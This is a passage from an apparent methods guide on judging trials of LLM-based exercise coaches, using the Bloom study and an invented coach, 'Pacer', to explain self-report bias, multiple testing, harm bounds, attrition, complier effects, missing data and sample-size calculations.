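People give fairly consistent answers when they repeat the questionnaire, but they can repeat their mistakes too. *A Validation Study of the Web-Based Physical Activity Questionnaire Active-Q* also found over-reporting, and lists forgetting and wanting to make a good impression as common reasons for wrong answers.

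In a randomised trial, over-reporting has little effect on the comparison between groups if both do it equally. Suppose everyone in a trial of Pacer actually exercises for 100 minutes a week and reports 150. The difference between the groups is still zero, which is correct. But people usually know whether they got the chatbot, and those who did may over-report more because they like it and want it to succeed. If they report 170 minutes while the other group still reports 150, Pacer appears to add 20 minutes of exercise a week when it has added none.

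An LLM coach can also change what people count as exercise. One Bloom participant had never thought of digging holes in the garden as exercise until using the app. Such a person could do the same gardening before and after starting to use the app but report it as exercise only afterwards. The later report may be more accurate, but the increase in reported exercise would not be a change in behaviour.

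Bloom's overall figures show no sign of this problem. Self-reported activity, in minutes a week weighted by how strenuous the activity is, rose by almost the same amount in both groups (334 with the LLM and 346 without it). Still, a trial whose main claim is about movement should measure it with a device where it can. Questionnaires are the right tool for enjoyment, confidence and pain, which a watch can't record.

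### Testing many outcomes

At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, a trial of a coach that has no effect has a 19% chance of at least one false positive if it tests four independent outcomes, a 64% chance if it tests 20, and an 88% chance if it tests 42.

Real outcomes are rarely independent, because a person who finds exercise easier will probably also enjoy it more. False positives therefore tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but leaves the average number at 42 × 0.05, or about two, for 42 outcomes. If the LLM group happened to include a few unusually cheerful people, their answers to several related questions would all favour the LLM, and an accident could look like a consistent pattern.

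The simplest protection is a single primary outcome. Researchers who want to test several can adjust for the number of tests. Jörke and colleagues did this for the watch data using Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value has to pass the strictest threshold, the next smallest a slightly looser one, and so on.

They did no significance tests on the surveys, because they had collected many measures without strong expectations and wanted to avoid spurious findings. It was honest to present these results as descriptive, but omitting the tests doesn't remove the risk of spurious findings. Their full table has 42 before-and-after changes for each group, including some averages of other rows. Anyone who picks out the largest differences will include some that are due to chance, and will have no p-values to help identify these.

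### Bloom's claim about mindsets

The claim that attracted most attention was that the LLM changed how people thought about exercise. These are some of the main survey results:

| Survey measure | Change with the LLM | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's current activity is adequate and good for one's health (1 to 5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Seeing exercise as enjoyable (1 to 5) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
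| Self-efficacy, or confidence in being able to exercise regularly (1 to 5) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Motivation to be more active and healthier (1 to 5) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Usability of the app (0 to 100) | −11.6 | −4.7 |

The first row has the best evidence. Based on the standard deviations in the paper, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.44-point difference between the groups' gains is about 0 to 0.9. This makes the result borderline even before any correction for the other 41 rows. The LLM group finished 0.24 points higher, but it started 0.2 points lower, so part of its larger gain may be a return towards the average.

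The evidence for a difference in enjoyment is much weaker. The difference was 0.11 points before rounding, and a similar calculation gives an interval from about −0.15 to 0.37.

According to the abstract, there were "important shifts in psychological outcomes", and people with the LLM reported stronger beliefs that activity was beneficial, greater enjoyment and more self-compassion. "Important" is too strong for a borderline result, a difference of about a tenth of a point, and an outcome that was not measured on a scale. That last outcome, self-compassion, comes from the interviews, in which people described being kinder to themselves after missing a session. The abstract leaves out self-efficacy and the larger fall in usability.

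The interviews are evidence, and they add detail that a five-point scale cannot. People who used the LLM described changes in their views more specifically than the control group did. But one researcher coded most of the transcripts, and any mention of chatting with Beebo would have revealed which group the speaker was in. Over the four weeks, Beebo had also asked the LLM group about their reasons and feelings, so they may simply have become better at talking about them.

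Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) goes further than the paper it publicises. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) helped to fund Bloom, and its director, James Landay, co-wrote the paper. The article reports that activity rose by about the same amount in both groups, but quotes the lead author, Matthew Jörke, as saying that the LLM added "a change in mindset". Jörke also says that Beebo helped people see that "they are capable" and that activity is "not that hard". Weekly ratings of how easy exercise felt rose more with the LLM, which gives some support to the second claim. The surveys do not support the first, because self-efficacy did not change in either group.

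Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* republished the article and added a line about the app's "effectiveness" in "fostering user autonomy and motivation". People with the LLM felt more involved in choosing their plans, which is a form of autonomy, but motivation rose slightly in the control group and not at all in the LLM group.

According to a summary on the same page, Bloom users "developed healthier mindsets about exercise". They did, but the control group's belief that its activity was adequate also rose, by nearly two-thirds as much. As with steps, the effect of the LLM is at most the difference between the two groups' changes.

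### When a belief can stand in for behaviour

Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug will prevent strokes because many trials have shown that lowering it does prevent them. A belief could be measured in place of exercise in the same way, but a correlation between the two is not enough, since people may believe they get enough exercise because they already do. This is particularly likely with Bloom's main measure, whose questions are about the person's current level of activity.

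The correlations give some idea of which beliefs to watch. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* found that people's intentions, their sense of being capable and their expectation of enjoyment all had medium to large correlations with behaviour. The Bloom groups hardly differed on any of these three. They differed most in the belief that their current activity is adequate, and it isn't obvious that this belief makes people more active.

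Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, explain why feeling active enough could either reduce or increase activity. People may ease off because the goal seems close, or the good feeling may reward them for continuing and help them to see themselves as healthy people. Bloom's LLM group became more satisfied with its activity, while its stated intention to do more fell very slightly. This fits the first possibility, but the fall is far too small to be evidence for it.

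Zahrt and colleagues, who include Landay, also tested the question directly. They gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks and, after the first week, randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw accurate step counts, one saw counts that were 40% too low, and one saw counts that were 40% too high. The fourth saw accurate counts and had a short online lesson, with three videos and exercises in noticing everyday activity, counting it as exercise and taking credit for it.

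On a seven-point scale, participants' belief that their activity is adequate rose by 0.61 with the lesson and by 0.29 with accurate counts alone, a significant difference. But daily steps rose by 166 with the lesson and 211 without it, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The intervals extended several hundred steps in each direction, so a modest effect on walking remains possible.

People who had the lesson reported slightly more activity of other kinds. They may have been more active in ways that a step count misses, or they may have started counting housework as activity, as the lesson encouraged them to do.

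This trial is the closest available test of Bloom's idea, and it suggests that a coach can change this belief without making people walk more. The belief may also matter in itself. People who saw counts that were too low walked no less, but their mental health got slightly worse and their blood pressure and heart rate rose relative to the group with accurate counts. Zahrt and colleagues measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and they call all their results preliminary.

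Jörke and colleagues respond by citing the transtheoretical model, which divides behaviour change into stages. In this model, attitudes matter most in the early stages, before people have begun to act. As people come to see more advantages and fewer drawbacks in exercise, they become more likely to keep it up in the long run. Four weeks may therefore have been too short for better attitudes to lead to more activity. Jörke and colleagues also argue that positive beliefs about exercise can improve health directly.

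The reply is plausible, and the paper presents it as a reason for longer studies, not as proof. One weakness is that most of Bloom's participants were already preparing to become more active or had started. In the model, attitudes matter less for them than for people who are still deciding.

A longer trial could test the prediction by measuring beliefs after four weeks and steps after six months or a year. If the LLM group's beliefs improved more than the control group's and it was later walking more, that would support the theory. It wouldn't prove that the change in beliefs caused the extra walking, since the coach might have helped in some other way. Several trials of different coaches would provide better evidence if the coaches that changed the belief most also increased activity most. Until such trials exist, a change in this belief can support a claim on the fourth rung of the ladder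 of claims, but not one on the fifth.

### Harms

Under item 19, authors report all important harms and unintended effects in each group. The breakdown by group is essential because people who take up exercise sometimes get hurt, with or without a chatbot. If three people using Pacer and three using a step counter sprain an ankle, there is no reason to blame Pacer.

Researchers also have to look for harms equally carefully in both groups. Someone with a sore knee may mention it to Pacer, and the transcript will record it, while someone with a step counter has nobody to tell. Pacer could then seem to cause more injuries just because it asks how people are. To avoid this, researchers should ask both groups the same questions about injuries, distress and other problems at the same times, and separately count any problems found only in transcripts.

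The Bloom paper describes technical faults and frustrating conversations, which subitem 19-i covers, but it gives no count of injuries or other adverse events in either group, so it doesn't establish that there were none. Jörke and colleagues also warn that people could become attached to a friendly chatbot or rely on it too much, but none of their questionnaires measured this. The safety filters can't replace such measurements because they check what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the people who read it.

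Even when harms are counted carefully, finding none in a small study reveals little about the risk of harm. Suppose 16 people use a coach, as in the GPTCoach study, and none is harmed. Let r be the true probability that a user is harmed, and assume it is the same for everyone and that harm to one person doesn't affect the risk to another. Each person then has a probability of 1 − r of not being harmed, so the probability that none of the 16 is harmed is (1 − r)¹⁶.

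The upper limit of a one-sided 95% bound is the value of r at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)¹⁶ = 0.05

1 − r = 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.829

r ≈ 0.171, or about 17%

A coach that harms one user in six would therefore harm nobody in about 5% of studies this size, and one that harms one user in ten would harm nobody in about 19% of them. The 17% is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower, but the study can't rule it out. For other sizes, replace 16 with the number of people who used the coach:

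| People who used the coach, with no harm seen | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of people gives a good approximation for groups of more than about 30. The second row applies to a study like Bloom, because only 26 of its 54 participants had the LLM.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm, and it applies only to the period they observed. Jörke and colleagues sat with each GPTCoach user for an hour, so they could have spotted an upsetting reply, but not a back injury the following week while the user was carrying out the plan.

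## How much people use the coach, and who drops out

On the last day of the Bloom study, people in the control group spent an average of 12 seconds in the app, yet only two of the 56 people who enrolled had left the study. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) distinguishes between non-use attrition and dropout attrition. In non-use attrition, participants stop using the product, whether or not they stay in the study. In dropout attrition, researchers lose touch with participants and can't measure their outcomes.

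Eysenbach expected non-use and dropout to occur together, because people who lose interest in an app often stop answering questionnaires about it. But non-use makes a coach's effect smaller and harder to detect, while dropout can make a useless coach look effective.

### The law of attrition

Eysenbach's "law" is an observation that in any digital health trial, a substantial share of people stop using the product or drop out. People in drug trials are usually under closer supervision, and some notice quickly that the drug is helping. Nobody has to open an app, and stopping takes no effort. These are Eysenbach's main examples:

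| Programme | People at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Website for panic disorder | 1,161 | 12 completed the 12-week programme |
| MoodGYM, a website for depression, open to anyone | 19,607 | 97 completed all five modules |
| MoodGYM in a randomised trial | 182 | 41 completed all five modules |
| Messaging system for heart failure patients | 58 | 26 used it over three months, and four still used it after three years |
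| Two online programmes for stopping smoking | 11,969 | 35% answered the follow-up questionnaire |

The completion rate for MoodGYM was 0.5% on the open website and 22.5% in the trial. Eysenbach attributed the gap to "push" factors, such as research assistants contacting participants. Some of the gap is probably also due to differences between the users, since people who join a trial have agreed to take part, while many visitors to a free website are just browsing.

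Users of another website, LinkMedica, liked it but wouldn't use it for long, mainly because it "did not fit into their everyday lives". High ratings for an LLM coach are therefore weak evidence that people will keep using it.

Eysenbach recommended plotting the share of people who still use a product over time. If the same fraction of the remaining users stops every week, the curve falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If Pacer loses 10% of its remaining users each week, the share left after t weeks is 0.9ᵗ. Half have stopped after about 6.6 weeks, which is Pacer's "usage half-life", and 28% remain after 12 weeks.

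Real curves can have other shapes. Eysenbach sketched one with an early plateau while people are curious, a steep fall as the product disappoints some of them, and a long flat stretch while a stable group of committed users remains. An L-shaped curve has no early plateau, perhaps because the study enrolled many people who were never very interested. The heart failure system's curve seems closest to the L shape. More than half of the patients gave up early, but the decline then slowed, leaving 16 users after one year, eight after two and four after three.

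The shape of an attrition curve gives only a hint about why people left. Drawing on Everett Rogers's work on how new ideas spread, Eysenbach distinguished people who give up on a product because it disappoints them from people who have found something better. An LLM coach is at high risk of losing people for the second reason, because a general-purpose chatbot is always within reach. The usage log looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask people why they stopped.

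### How many people drop out

Several reviews have pooled dropout rates. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers randomised trials of mental health chatbots. Its search was run in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so its figures describe an older generation of chatbots. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* covers mental health apps in general. *Factors Influencing Adherence to Digital Lifestyle Interventions for Adolescents* (Boumparis, Studhalter and colleagues, 2026) covers programmes on exercise, diet, weight, alcohol and tobacco. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* (Meyerowitz-Katz, Ravi and colleagues, 2020) has the highest and probably best-known figure.

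| Programmes | Studies | Average dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health chatbots | 41 trials | 21.8% |
| Mental health apps | 169 trials | 28.0% |
| Digital lifestyle programmes for adolescents | 108 comparisons | 16.9% |
| Apps for chronic disease | 17 studies | 43% |

The last figure may not be comparable with the others. Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues define attrition as patients not using the app, whereas Jabir and colleagues counted people who did not complete the final assessment. The chronic disease review also included studies that were not trials, and *From Prediction to Interaction* gives the review's dropout rate for observational studies as 49%.

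Dropout varies so much between studies that the average doesn't reliably predict the rate in any one of them. Boumparis and colleagues estimated that dropout in a new study could plausibly fall between 1.7% and 70.3%. Among the trials in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, one had a dropout rate of 72%, while the others were missing about 10% of their data.

Dropout in the chatbot trials averaged 18% in those of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. In *App-Based Physical Activity Intervention Among Women With Prior Hypertensive Pregnancy Disorder*, which followed the same people for over a year, dropout rose from 27% at week 9 to 41% at week 21 and 71% at week 61.

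Dropout is often higher among people who get the app than in the control group. In the 169 trials of mental health apps, it averaged 28.0% with the app and 23.7% in the control group. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, which covers 168 trials, also found that this difference was common. In *Patient motivation as a predictor of digital health intervention effects*, a review of cancer trials, the risk of dropping out was 66% higher with an app, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 171%.

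The difference is less certain for chatbots. Jabir and colleagues report ratios of 1.22 for short trials and 1.33 for longer ones, and the interval for short trials just includes 1. They call these figures log odds ratios but treat 1 as no difference, which makes sense only for ordinary odds ratios.

The coach group can lose more people than the control group, because a coach gives people more to do and someone who has not exercised may not want to discuss it. People on a waiting list also have a reason to stay until they get the product. But sometimes the control group loses more. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* describes a chatbot study by Suganuma and colleagues that lost 88% of its control group and 24% of its chatbot group.

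### Measuring use

People may stay in a study without using the coach much. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a small trial that compared an AI therapy app with ChatGPT. Only 39% of the therapy app group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Yet 64% and 60%, respectively, answered the follow-up survey, so dropout rates alone would not have shown the difference in use.

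In CONSORT-EHEALTH, item 5-ix covers the intended dose, item 6a-ii covers how authors defined and measured use, and item 17a-i covers how much people used the product. JMIR's form also has a compulsory question about what share of people who start using the product still use it as recommended after three months. A four-week study could not give a percentage.

Researchers need to define "use" because they can measure it in several ways from an app's log. In week 12 of a trial with 100 people, 80 might still have Pacer installed, 50 might open it, 35 might send it a message and 20 might complete the weekly check-in. Its developers could describe any of these groups as active users. If the intended dose is one check-in a week, adherence that week is 20%.

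Subitem 16-i therefore covers "multiple denominators", meaning the number of people at each level of participation and use. In *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, researchers assigned 858 young people to a chatbot. Of these, 327 opened it and 258 completed at least one of its exercises, which was enough to count as adherence. Adherence was 79% among those who opened the chatbot but 30% among everyone assigned to it, because the second figure includes the 531 people who never opened it.

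Excluding people can distort figures on use in other ways. *Usage and Daily Attrition of a Smartphone-Based Health Behavior Intervention* reports that participants kept using a health app for an average of 25 days out of 42, compared with six days in a group that got the usual treatment. But the analysis left out everyone who had not answered the final questionnaires. Those people had probably stopped using the app sooner than the rest, so 25 days is likely an overestimate.

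Only 14 of the 23 studies in *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* reported adherence. Some researchers publish data on use in a separate paper from the outcomes. Eysenbach objected to this in the editorial that introduced the CONSORT-EHEALTH checklist, because readers need both to make sense of a result. If a coach had no effect, for example, readers need to know whether people used it and didn't benefit, or hardly used it.

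### Time in the app

The LLM group's advantage over the control group was clearest in Bloom's usage logs. The LLM group spent 5.6 times as long in the app. Their average time fell from 428 seconds on the first day to 146 on the last, while the control group's fell from 126 to 12. The LLM group also spent longer on every screen, so the chat explains only part of the difference. Jörke and colleagues suggest that personalisation may have made people more engaged with the app.

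They may be right, but time is a crude measure of engagement. Beebo's long messages take time to read, and someone who spends five minutes trying to correct a faulty plan counts as a heavy user. The log also doesn't capture use of some of the features that people in both groups found most useful, because they could see the garden on their lock screen and read a notification without opening the app.

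Very different patterns of use can also produce the same average. The control group's 12 seconds could mean that everyone looked briefly at their plan, or that one person in ten spent two minutes on it and the others never opened the app. Researchers could tell these patterns apart with the attrition diagram described in subitem 13b-i, which shows the share of each group still using the product over time.

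Engagement with a coach is useful when it helps people towards their goal. This might mean making a plan, carrying it out and changing it sensibly after a missed session. Bloom's participants edited their plans an average of 6.9 times a week with the LLM and 5.6 times without it, and completed 87% and 83% of their planned exercise time respectively. These measures are closer to the purpose of coaching than time in the app, but they can also mislead. If Beebo persuades someone to plan a 15-minute walk instead of a 30-minute one, that person may complete more of the plan while walking less.

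Some people may use the coach less because they no longer need it, for example because they now walk to work every morning. Others stop because they have given up on exercise. Only data on their activity can tell these groups apart.

The extra time in Bloom did not come with a demonstrated gain in activity. The logs rule out the explanation that people ignored the LLM. Everyone in the LLM group set up the app with a researcher's help, including a first conversation with Beebo, and on average they were still spending more than two minutes a day in the app at the end. Under subitem 1b-v, reports of trials with negative results should discuss whether lack of use could be the reason.

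### Comparing users with non-users

When a trial finds no effect overall, researchers may compare heavy users with light users, but a difference between them can't show on its own that the coach works. People who used Pacer every day might walk more than people who rarely opened it for other reasons. Keen people are more likely both to use a coach and to walk. Walking can also lead to use, because people like to open an app after a good day and see their total. A bout of flu would reduce both use and walking.

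The published evidence on use and outcomes may be skewed as well. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* covers 28 studies of apps for depression and anxiety, but only 13 gave enough data to pool. Another seven reported no significant link between use and outcomes but did not give the figures. The reviewers sensibly checked their result by assuming a correlation of zero in those seven. Even an accurate correlation would not show that more use causes better outcomes.

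The size of the error can be large. In this invented trial, 100 people get Pacer and 100 get a step counter. Each group contains 60 people who would use Pacer if they had it and 40 who wouldn't. Pacer adds 500 steps a day for those who use it and does nothing for the others:

| Average daily steps | 60 people who would use Pacer | 40 people who wouldn't | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given Pacer | 7,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
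| Given a step counter | 7,000 | 5,000 | 6,200 |

Comparing users with non-users in the Pacer group gives a difference of 2,500 steps, and comparing Pacer's users with the whole control group gives 1,300. Both are far above the true effect of 500, because the people who use Pacer would have walked more anyway. The right comparison is between Pacer's users, at 7,500 steps, and the people in the control group who would have used it, at 7,000. The researchers can't make that comparison directly because they don't know who those people are.

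Suganuma and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their chatbot study. After the dropouts, they excluded another 236 people from the chatbot group who had not completed at least 15 days, which left 191 of the original 559. Under subitem 18-i, authors who compare only users must stress that these people selected themselves and are no longer an unbiased sample from a randomised trial.

### The effect on people who use the coach

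There is a better way to estimate the effect on users. The intention-to-treat difference in the invented trial is 6,500 − 6,200 = 300 steps. It is an average over the 60% of people who would use Pacer, for whom the effect is E, and the 40% who wouldn't, for whom it is zero:

300 = 0.6 × E + 0.4 × 0

E = 300 / 0.6 = 500

Statisticians call E the complier average causal effect, where a complier is someone who uses the product if assigned to it and doesn't otherwise. The method recovers the correct answer without identifying the compliers in the control group. It works because chance made the share of potential users about the same in both groups. But it depends on several assumptions:

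- Chance decided who got Pacer, and the researchers have outcomes for everyone, or have dealt properly with any that are missing.
- Nobody in the control group can use Pacer.
- Being assigned to Pacer makes no difference to people who don't use it.
- One person's assignment does not affect anyone else's steps.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for a coach that sends notifications. A message at 8 a.m. may get someone out of the house even if they never open the app. If Pacer's messages add 100 steps a day for the 40% of participants who don't use it, they account for 40 of the 300 steps. The effect on users is then 260 / 0.6, or about 433 steps.

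The estimated effect also depends on who counts as a user. If the researchers count only the 30% of people who completed all 12 weekly check-ins, dividing 300 by 0.3 gives an effect of 1,000 steps. This is too high if people who completed six check-ins also benefited, because the calculation attributes their gains to the 30%. Counting anyone who used Pacer at all avoids this problem, but the result then averages over people who used it once and people who used it every day.

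The calculation doesn't make an inconclusive trial conclusive. If the 95% interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from −100 to 700 steps, the interval for users runs from roughly −167 to 1,167 and still includes zero. In the Brazilian trial, 38% of those assigned to the chatbot opened it, so the researchers would have to multiply both any difference between the groups and its uncertainty by about 2.6.

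A health service still needs the 300-step figure, but someone who is sure to use Pacer may be more interested in the 500-step figure. The latter applies only to the kind of people who used Pacer in the trial, so it doesn't show what would happen if somebody persuaded the other 40% to try it.

Eysenbach also suggested a "run-in and withdrawal" design. People in the app group use the app until the less interested have given up. Researchers then randomly assign the remaining users to keep the app or lose it. This gives a fair comparison among committed users, but only if the app's effect ends when people stop using it. The design would therefore suit a messaging service better than a health coach. If Pacer had helped people to form lasting habits, those who lost it would carry on walking, and the trial would show no difference.

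### When outcomes are missing

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps people in their assigned group even if they never use the coach, but the step counts of people who drop out are still missing. If those people differ from the ones who stay, the groups are no longer comparable.

In another invented trial, Pacer has no effect. Each group of 100 contains 50 people who walk 8,000 steps a day and 50 who walk 5,000. Pacer's questions about progress embarrass some of the less active people, and 25 of them leave before the final measurement, while only five less active people leave the control group. The first two rows show the results with and without these losses:

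| Whose steps the researchers have | Pacer | Control | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 6,500 | 6,500 | 0 |
| All but 25 less active people with Pacer and five in the control group | 7,000 | 6,579 | 421 |
| All but 25 less active people with Pacer and 25 more active people in the control group | 7,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The comparison shows an effect of 421 steps when there is no real effect. In the last row, the keenest people in the control group leave because they wanted a coach and have found one elsewhere. Both groups lose exactly 25% of their participants, but the false effect is more than twice as large. Equal dropout rates therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison.

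Dropout can be selective in real trials. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 people, significantly more people had dropped out of the chatbot group than the other group by the one-month follow-up. Across both groups, the people who left had started with worse symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who stayed. The researchers don't know why people left because they did not survey them.

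In the trial of ChatGPT and the therapy app, people who had a more positive attitude to AI at the start were more likely to answer the follow-up survey. An LLM coach's final ratings may therefore come disproportionately from people who already liked AI.

Subitem 12a-i covers how the analysis handled people who dropped out or did not use the product. It strongly discourages complete-case analysis, which includes only people with full data and produced the false effects in the table. Under subitem 16-ii, the main analysis should be by intention to treat, and any comparison limited to users should be secondary.

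The subitem also warns about simple ways of filling gaps, such as carrying forward a person's last recorded value. If Maria had left the trial in February, when she was walking 6,000 steps a day, this method would record 6,000 for April as well, even though lighter evenings had made everyone else more active. In a spring trial, the group with more dropouts would look worse even if activity had risen equally in both groups.

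In 2005, Eysenbach described intention-to-treat analysis as one that assumes negative or neutral outcomes for everyone who drops out. This seemingly cautious assumption can still mislead, because it makes the coach look better if most of the dropouts are in the control group.

### Better ways to handle missing data

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times, to reflect the uncertainty about the true value. For a 12-week trial of Pacer, it would work like this:

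1. The researchers build a model that predicts steps in week 12 from what they know about each person, such as their assigned group, baseline steps, steps in earlier weeks and use of the app.
2. For each missing value, the computer draws a plausible number at random from the model's predictions. Someone who left in week 6 might get 5,700 steps.
3. The computer repeats this to create, say, 20 complete datasets. The same person might get 6,400 steps in the second and 5,100 in the third.
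4. The researchers estimate Pacer's effect in each dataset and average the 20 estimates.
5. They combine the ordinary uncertainty within each dataset with the variation between datasets.

The total variance is W + (1 + 1/m) × B, where W is the average squared standard error within the datasets, B is the variance of the estimates between them, and m is the number of datasets. For example, if the standard error is 150 steps within each dataset and the standard deviation between the 20 estimates is 60, the total variance is 150² + 1.05 × 60² = 26,280, which gives a standard error of about 162 steps. The extra 12 steps reflect uncertainty about the missing values. An analysis that filled each gap once and treated the guesses as real data would leave out this uncertainty.

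A mixed model uses the available data without filling in missing values. It estimates each person's usual level of activity together with the average pattern in each group. Someone who leaves after three weeks still contributes 21 days of data, and the model uses the other participants' data to estimate the group's later average. This method suits daily watch data better than a questionnaire that people answer only at the beginning and end.

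Both methods usually assume that the data are "missing at random", which means that among people with the same recorded data, those who left would have had similar outcomes to those who stayed. Despite the name, the assumption is reasonable if less active people tend to leave, as long as the researchers have recorded their low activity. It fails if people leave because of something the researchers didn't record, such as a knee injury the day after their last upload.

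*Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”* reports an 18-month trial that lost 41.7% of the app group and 37.5% of the control group. The people who left differed in age, cognitive decline and the burden on their carers from those who stayed. The researchers acknowledged that the losses might not have been random and used multiple imputation as a check, but this can adjust only for the differences they recorded.

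A statistical test can't prove that data are missing completely at random, particularly in a small trial, though it can provide evidence that they aren't. The review of rule-based and LLM chatbots rated most of its trials as having a low risk of bias from missing data, partly because such a test had "confirmed" that the data were missing completely at random. A better reason to expect little bias is that only about 10% of the data were missing.

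A sensitivity analysis tests how much the result depends on the assumption. Suppose Pacer's estimated effect is 300 steps, 25% of its group are missing, and nobody is missing from the control group. The researchers can repeat the analysis assuming that the missing people walked 400 fewer steps than the model predicted. This lowers the group's average by 0.25 × 400 = 100 steps, which reduces the effect to 200. The effect would be zero if the missing people walked 300 / 0.25 = 1,200 fewer steps. Readers can then judge whether a gap that large is believable. If only 5% were missing, the gap would have to be 6,000 steps, which is hardly possible for people who walk about that much in total.

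### Missing data in Bloom

Losing only two of 56 participants is a very good result, and the dropouts could hardly have changed the study's finding of no clear difference. It would still be useful to know which group they came from. The groups probably started at equal size, and the LLM group ended with 26 people and the control group with 28, so both dropouts may have come from the LLM group. That would be 7% of the LLM group and none of the control group.

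Gaps in the activity data were a bigger problem. Jörke and colleagues attribute them to causes such as privacy settings, failed uploads and people forgetting to wear their watch. They excluded anyone with fewer than 30 days of baseline data or at least three missing days during the study:

| Measure | People in the analysis | Share of the 54 excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and distance | 54 | 0% |
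| Active energy burned | 41 | 24% |
| Exercise time | 36 | 33% |

The loss of exercise-time data is especially unfortunate because exercise time is a better measure than steps for people with varied plans, as many in the LLM group had. People who often forget their watch may be less interested in exercise. If so, excluding them could have made the remaining groups more active than the full sample, and could have biased the comparison if the exclusions affected one group more than the other.

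Step and distance data may be less complete than they look. An iPhone can count steps without a watch, which probably explains why everyone had enough data. But if someone leaves their watch on the charger and walks around the house without their phone, neither device records those steps, and the day will look inactive rather than missing.

The researchers dealt with these problems fairly well. They used a mixed model, with days grouped into weeks and weeks grouped by person, so participants could contribute different numbers of days. They also repeated the analysis with everyone included and report that no effect changed in direction or significance.

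This is good evidence that both groups became more active, because that result was significant with and without the exclusions. It is less informative about the LLM's effect, because the difference between the groups was far from significant to begin with, and a small study can easily stay inconclusive even if including everyone changes the estimate a lot. The size of the estimates with everyone included would be more helpful than their significance. Including everyone also can't recover data from unrecorded days.

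### Retention outside a study

Bloom kept 96% of its participants for four weeks, but this is weak evidence of how many people would keep using it at home. Payment and supervision probably kept some of them from dropping out, and requiring three months of regular watch use had already excluded many people who quickly lose interest in health technology.

Figures from ordinary use are much lower. *From Prediction to Interaction* cites research on popular mental health apps in which the median app kept 3.9% of its users after 15 days and 3.3% after 30. Those figures probably include many people who downloaded a free app on a whim, so they would underestimate how many patients keep using a coach their doctor recommended. But even if Bloom kept ten times as many people as the median app, about two-thirds would stop using it within a month.

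Four weeks is also too short to show where use is heading. In the LLM group, time in the app fell by about 10 seconds a day. At that rate, it would have reached zero in the seventh week. If it had instead kept falling by the same proportion each day, halving about every 17 days, people would still have spent about 16 seconds a day in the app after 12 weeks. It might also have levelled off at two minutes a day, with a stable group of people who liked talking to Beebo. The start and end figures fit all three patterns, and the researchers could tell them apart only by continuing to record use after the payments and phone calls had stopped.

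## How many participants a behavioural claim needs

Bloom's 54 participants were enough to show that people became more active during the study, but too few to show whether the LLM contributed to the increase. Comparing groups takes many more people, because each group's average varies by chance and the difference between them is usually small.

### The formula

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no effect. To find how many people they need, they first express the effect in standard deviations (d). Suppose people's average daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500 and Pacer adds 750 steps a day. Then d = 750 / 2,500 = 0.3.

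The rest follows in four steps:

1. An estimate's standard error is its typical distance from the true effect. With n people in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2/n).
2. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them would fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of studies to find a significant benefit, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.
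4. This means that d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n = 2 × 2.80² / d², or about 15.7 / d² people per group.

After their study, Jörke and colleagues used statistical software to calculate how many people it would have taken to detect effects of three sizes. The formula gives nearly the same answers:

| Effect (d) | Extra steps a day, if the standard deviation is 2,500 | People in both groups, by the formula | People in both groups, according to the Bloom paper |
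|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 786 | – |
| 0.3 | 750 | 350 | 352 |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 126 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 50 | 52 |

The software's figures are slightly higher because it accounts for researchers having to estimate the standard deviation from their own data. For 54 people, it gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.78. A smaller effect would have had less than an 80% chance of reaching significance.

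Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by d², so the choice of d is the most important decision in the calculation. An effect of about 0.3 is a reasonable guess for a phone-based exercise programme. *Assessing the Pragmatic Nature of Mobile Health Interventions Promoting Physical Activity* pooled 17 such programmes and found an average effect of 0.29 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.46). But Bloom's control group also had a good exercise app, so the LLM could add only what that app did not already provide. If the LLM added an effect of 0.15, a trial would need about 1,400 people.

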